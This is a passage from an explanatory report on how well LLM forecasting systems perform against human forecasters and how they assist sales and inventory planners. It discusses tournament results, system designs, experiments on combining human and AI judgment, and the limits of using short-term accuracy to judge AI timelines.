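| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1, as implied by the p-value |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would appear 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that they are equally good. The interval is more informative because it rules out a professional lead of the size seen in mid-2025 but is compatible with a lead of about six points for either side.

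The summer contest's score is closer to zero than the spring one's, but its interval is wider, so it is not better evidence of equality. The change between the two seasons was well within the range of chance (p = 0.784). The Q4 2024 result was not statistically significant either, though few people would call its average of −8.9 a tie. In 2026, the estimated gap became small and, in spring at least, fairly precise.

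The professionals won 64% of the spring questions, which would be unlikely if each question were a coin toss, but the bots often won by larger margins. This can happen when one side is more confident. If one team gives likely events a 95% chance and another gives them 85%, the first will score better on most questions but much worse on the few where the event doesn't happen. So the 64% isn't good evidence that the professionals were more accurate overall.

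People still held the very top individual rankings. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the first ten places, down from nine in spring. With 274 bots in the summer contest, a few probably ranked high through luck, which makes the four professionals' results more impressive. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, because weak forecasters can lower a median.

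Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's professionals had won every contest "by a large margin". That was true of most of the results then available, but the spring analysis, published in September as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), has made it out of date. Bots have also done well in Metaculus's open tournaments. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup in August 2026, before it had finished. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots, but had written a year earlier that LLMs could not compete with the best human forecasters.

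### What a forecasting system adds to a model

Most of the leading entries are LLMs with a good deal of software around them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one such system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in unusual detail:

1. Several agents, which are LLMs that can use search tools, research the question separately. Each decides what to search for next after reading what it has already found.
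2. Each agent gives a probability and its reasons.
3. A supervisor agent looks for points on which the others disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and produces a combined forecast.
4. A statistical correction called Platt scaling moves the forecast, usually away from 50%.

Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system planned its searches in advance, so it could not follow up on a surprising article. Alur and colleagues found that letting agents choose their searches as they went gave far better results. They also found that single runs were unstable, since one agent might miss a key fact and another might start from the wrong historical frequency. Averaging many runs fixed much of this. Asking an LLM to merge the forecasts worked worse than averaging, because the LLM gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor agent helped only when its job was to look for missing facts.

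The last step deals with hedging. LLMs tend to say 60% when the evidence supports 85%, which Alur and colleagues attribute to the way developers train them to please human raters. Platt scaling works on the odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

ln(new odds) = *a* × ln(old odds) + *b*

The developer chooses *a* and *b* to fit past questions. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, for example, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%, 90% becomes 98.8%, and 50% stays the same. The correction helps only if the model hedges. According to Bastani and colleagues, Cassi doesn't use it because it found that current LLMs are already well calibrated.

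Alur and colleagues report that their system equaled the superforecasters on ForecastBench, months before the institute's live leaderboard showed parity. They had to test it on 2024 questions whose answers were already known, so they built a filter to catch leaked information. The later live results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on such a filter. On 1,610 harder questions from a busy prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the average of their forecasts was more accurate than the market alone. Halawi and colleagues had found tentative evidence of the same benefit in 2024.

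It's hard to say how much of the progress comes from this extra software and how much from better models. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot with one prompt and a news search came second of 96. By spring 2026, the best such bot was only 18th of 173, but it used GPT-5.1, while most of the leading teams that answered a survey used the newer GPT-5.4. Making a model reason for longer also helped in all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared. xAI's entry, which tied with Cassi's in January 2026, used only ordinary search and coding tools and averaged eight forecasts.

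### What this changes about the 2023 results

Schoenegger and Park found that an LLM forecast world events far less accurately than a human crowd, but this no longer holds for the best systems. Nor do the best systems trail the crowd by as much as Halawi and colleagues' system did. Their finding that a market price is very hard to beat has held up much better. An LLM without a price or a good search tool can still do little better than guess on market questions.

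None of these tests covers sales during promotions, which caused most of the errors in Abolghasemi and colleagues' experiment. ForecastBench's dataset questions come closest, because they also start from a time series, and AI systems have done especially well on them. But forecasters answer these questions with the probability that a series will pass a threshold, whereas a retailer needs to know how many units it will sell. The questions also don't usually include information about a planned change, such as a price cut, that will break the pattern in the data.

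Some of Metaculus's numeric questions resemble sales forecasting, such as one that asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The bots outscored the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions that spring, but there were only 27 such questions. A system that can estimate Tesla's deliveries from news reports may still misjudge how a promotion will affect breakfast cereal sales, because there is usually no news about it.

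## Language models as aids to forecasters and planners

Comparing people with models doesn't show how well they work together. A model that is less accurate than a person may still pick up information the person missed, and an accurate model can do harm if people follow it when it's wrong. Abolghasemi and colleagues advised retailers to combine AI with human judgment but hadn't tested any combination. Several later experiments tested people and models working together.

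### An assistant for ordinary forecasters

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave chat assistants to 991 people from an online research platform. In November 2023 the participants forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the ruble and the bitcoin network's computing power (its "hash rate"). Everyone had to consult their assistant at least once, and the researchers assigned one of three at random:

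- GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, starting from how similar cases had turned out
- the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore similar cases
- for the control group, an older and weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all

The researchers divided the errors on each question by their standard deviation in the control group so they could average errors across questions with different units. They also scored each group's median forecast.

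| Assistant | Mean individual error | Without the bitcoin question | Error of the group median | Without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The superforecasting assistant cut the average person's error by 24% compared with the control group, and the overconfident one cut it by 28%. The difference between the two was not significant, which is odd because when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the overconfident one was further off on all six questions and overshot one by 471%.

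The bitcoin question explains much of this. Many participants gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. The median answer in the overconfident group was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the gains were 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the overconfident one. Both assistants beat the control with or without it, but their ranking is uncertain because Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data.

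The results for the group medians also depend on the bitcoin question. Without it, the overconfident assistant nearly doubled the error of the median forecast, even though it made the average individual more accurate. An assistant can probably have both effects if it steers people away from wild guesses but toward the same wrong number. Wild guesses have little effect on a median anyway, but an error that everyone shares shifts it. This would matter to a company that pools forecasts from employees who all consult the same model.

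No group worked without an assistant, so the researchers can't rule out that the weak model given to the control group made its forecasts worse, though they think this unlikely. They also didn't compare the participants' forecasts with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The participants may have improved simply by copying a better forecaster, in which case the company could use the model's forecasts without them.

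### Correcting a sales forecast

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, from a team at the travel company Trip.com, describes a system whose job is closer to a sales planner's. A statistical model called TimesFM makes a baseline forecast, and an LLM agent then looks up holidays, past sales and notes on its own earlier mistakes. The agent can't change the sales history or the baseline. It works on a copy, using only four operations: start from the baseline, change a range of dates (by multiplying, adding or capping), replace the values on particular dates, or apply a list of such changes. It has to record evidence and a confidence level for every change. The level is 0.9 when two strong pieces of evidence agree, and 0.3 for an unsupported instruction from a user.

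The team tested the system on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route, where sales fall steeply during the Spring Festival. Over the nine days of the 2026 holiday, TimesFM's mean absolute percentage error was 263%. The error was 156% for Prophet, a common forecasting program that had the holiday dates, and 33% for the agent.

The agent achieved this by finding the sales from the previous year's festival and using them, day by day, as its forecast. That was sensible, but a simple rule could do the same, and the team didn't test one. So the comparison is stronger evidence for checking last year's holiday sales than for using an LLM.

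In a longer test of 126 days, the agent had the lowest error on all four holidays, but its mean absolute error over the whole period was 186, slightly worse than Prophet's 183 (the units are arbitrary because the team rescaled the sales figures). The published averages imply that on the 106 ordinary days the agent was off by about 205, TimesFM by 204 and Prophet by 153. The agent seems to have left its baseline forecast unchanged on ordinary days, so it kept the baseline's weaknesses. A better statistical model would have helped it more on those days than better reasoning about holidays.

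### Deciding how much to order

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, went a step further and let LLMs order stock. They built 1,320 ordering problems, 720 with artificial demand and 600 from the sales of the clothing chain H&M. Their formula estimates the average and the variability of demand from past sales, calculates a target stock level, and orders what is missing. The score is profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand and never holding leftover stock. These are the results with Gemini 3 Flash, one of three models they tried:

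| Method | All problems | Steady random demand | Rising demand | Some orders never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.802 | 0.626 | 0.154 |
| LLM alone | 0.494 | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.353 |
| Formula advises, LLM orders | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.385 |
| LLM forecasts, formula orders | 0.501 | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.218 |

The LLM helped when something had changed that the formula couldn't represent. For example, the formula counts a lost shipment as stock still on its way, so it may order nothing, while the LLM can infer that the shipment isn't coming.

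When demand varied randomly around a steady average, the LLM made things worse by finding patterns in the variation. In one problem, the average was 100 and the standard deviation was 25. Demand in one period was 145, which is 1.8 standard deviations above the average. A deviation at least that large, up or down, should occur by chance about once in 14 periods, but Gemini concluded that the average had risen to 130 or more and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. The next five values were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

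The LLM also responded little to changes in costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a missed sale cost the same as holding a leftover unit for one period, and in 76% when a missed sale cost 19 times as much. With the formula, the share of periods with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60%.

Baek and colleagues then had 69 people play three of the H&M problems as a game. Players who saw the formula's recommendation and made the final decision scored 0.466. Those who also saw the LLM's recommendation and its reasons scored 0.534, which beat the LLM using the formula without a person (0.482). When the LLM made the decisions and people advised it every four periods, the score was only 0.464. The players improved on the LLM mostly by catching cases it had missed in tasks it already did fairly well, such as spotting lost orders and allowing for the season.

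An average gain like this could arise without anyone benefiting from combining their own judgment with the LLM's, if weak players copied the LLM and strong ones ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated the minimum share of players who did better than both the LLM alone and their own likely score without it. This share was between 30% and 60%, depending on the product. The average effect was slightly but not significantly negative on one of the three products, which suggests that the LLM's advice made other players do worse.

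Neither this study nor Trip.com's retests the weakness on promotions that Abolghasemi and colleagues found in 2023. Planners know the dates of holidays in advance, as they do with promotions, but Trip.com's agent could look up how the same holiday had affected sales a year earlier, and a new promotion may have no such precedent. The closest case in the inventory study is a temporary spike or dip in demand, on which the LLM alone scored 0.595 and the formula 0.651. But the models in that study did not have to interpret an announcement of a coming promotion, which is what ChatGPT-3.5 got wrong.

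### What planners' adjustments are worth

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that planners' adjustments to software forecasts typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Downward adjustments usually improved accuracy, especially large ones, but upward adjustments were more likely to reduce it. The study found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues.

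This is awkward for promotions, because a planner whose baseline ignores the promotion has to adjust upward. The pooled result covers upward changes made for any reason, including optimism, so it doesn't mean that increases for promotions are wrong, but a company should check them separately.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a more favorable result from a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where some merchants could override the forecasts that fed the chain's ordering algorithm. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the forecasts unchanged. The experiment also confirmed that more accurate forecasts need not raise profit. If a part earns $9 when it sells and costs $1 to keep on the shelf, ordering ten too few loses $90 and ordering ten too many costs $10, although the absolute forecast error is the same.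 A merchant who leans toward high forecasts for such parts may therefore increase profit even if the forecasts look inaccurate.

Planners also respond differently to forecasts they believe come from AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analyzed about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. People lowered forecasts that had been too high and raised those that had been too low. After the same errors, they made larger corrections if they believed the forecasts came from AI, apparently because they had expected more of it. As the system improved, they adjusted less. The researchers recommend that planners step in only when they know of a special event that the system has no information about, such as a strike at a supplier.

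Abolghasemi and colleagues' advice to blend human and AI judgment has stronger evidence behind it now than when they gave it, at least for stock decisions in which a person sees the reasons for a recommendation and can override it. That evidence doesn't extend to routine changes by planners, which help only slightly more often than they hurt. None of these studies had people and LLMs work together on promotions.

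### Forecasting AI experiments

LLMs can also forecast AI research itself. Most tests of this concern single experiments, because these give quick and objective answers.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had LLMs propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds. They then ran the changed programs, and 269 produced usable results. Five models predicted the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half of their variance with the results. Kimi K3 did worst, with 69% and 0.13. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to lower the score, so the direction may have been easier to guess than in real research, where every change is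 supposed to help.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a score rose by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of about 1.2. But good forecasters should show this pattern too. If they can't tell which promising idea will be the big success, they should predict a moderate gain for each, which will be too low for the one that succeeds. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the slope of predictions against results should equal R², here 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme. When it predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 (0.49 ÷ 0.61).

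Unlike that study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) included human forecasters. It tested how well human experts and an LLM system could predict which of two research ideas would work better on a set of benchmarks. The LLM system was right 64.4% of the time and the experts 48.9%, about the same as chance. Special training seems to matter more than model size for this task, since *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past results equaled or beat frontier models.

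*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to testing forecasts of progress in the field as a whole. It tests models on scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including record scores on AI benchmarks, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

### Why short-term accuracy doesn't settle AI timelines

In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey, published forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median dates of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. By July the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the panel, was reporting that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. Matching their score falls short of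 beating it, but the public's date in particular now looks much too late. Many respondents doubted that the milestone would mean much, and one noted that after enough attempts some AI system would reach it by luck.

These results aren't enough reason to trust AI systems, or the people who forecast AI progress well, on when machines will be able to do all human work. Forecasters can be accurate on one measure of AI progress and far off on another. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median of 421 forecasters was very close on some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best actual score was 40.7%. But the forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

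Half of these people expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030, and the rest expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate on 2025, so the year's results give little reason to prefer either view. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* does note that the good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest the world is on track for the median forecast of 2030. The two groups disagree partly about whether high benchmark scores lead to useful work outside the benchmark, which another year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't resolve.

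Small errors also compound over longer periods. If one forecaster expects a quantity to double every year and another expects it to triple, their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 7.6 after five. The first year's result may be too noisy to show who is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covered a longer period, checking forecasts that 169 people had made in 2022 about AI, nuclear war and other risks. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, generalist superforecasters and subject experts were also about equally accurate overall. This result gives no reason to favor either group's forecasts for later in the century.

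### A check that a planner can run

Sales planners are in a better position, because they get an answer every week or month. They can find out whether an LLM helps by scoring four forecasts for the same past periods: the statistical forecast, the planner's adjusted version, the LLM's adjusted version, and the average of the two adjusted versions. Here is an invented example, with the APE in brackets:

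| Week | Actual sales | Statistical | Planner | LLM | Average of planner and LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no promotion | 1,000 | 970 (3%) | 1,060 (6%) | 1,010 (1%) | 1,035 (3.5%) |
| 2, no promotion | 800 | 824 (3%) | 880 (10%) | 840 (5%) | 860 (7.5%) |
| 3, promotion | 1,500 | 1,050 (30%) | 1,650 (10%) | 1,200 (20%) | 1,425 (5%) |
| 4, promotion | 2,000 | 1,100 (45%) | 2,200 (10%) | 1,500 (25%) | 1,850 (7.5%) |

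Over all four weeks, the average of the planner's and the LLM's forecasts has a mean absolute percentage error of 5.9%, against 20.3% for the statistical forecast. But in the weeks without a promotion, the statistical forecast has an error of 3%, against 5.5% for the average. The company should use the statistical forecast in ordinary weeks and the average for promotions, where the planner's forecasts are too high, the LLM's are too low, and the errors partly cancel.

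A reliable check must cover far more than four weeks. If the gap between two methods' errors typically varies by 12 points from one promotion to the next, nine promotions give a standard error of 4 points and 36 give 2. The LLM should be given only what the planner knew at the time, without later emails or sales reports. Part of the winner's lead on past data will be due to luck, so the company should also save all four forecasts for the next few promotions before the sales come in, then score the methods again.
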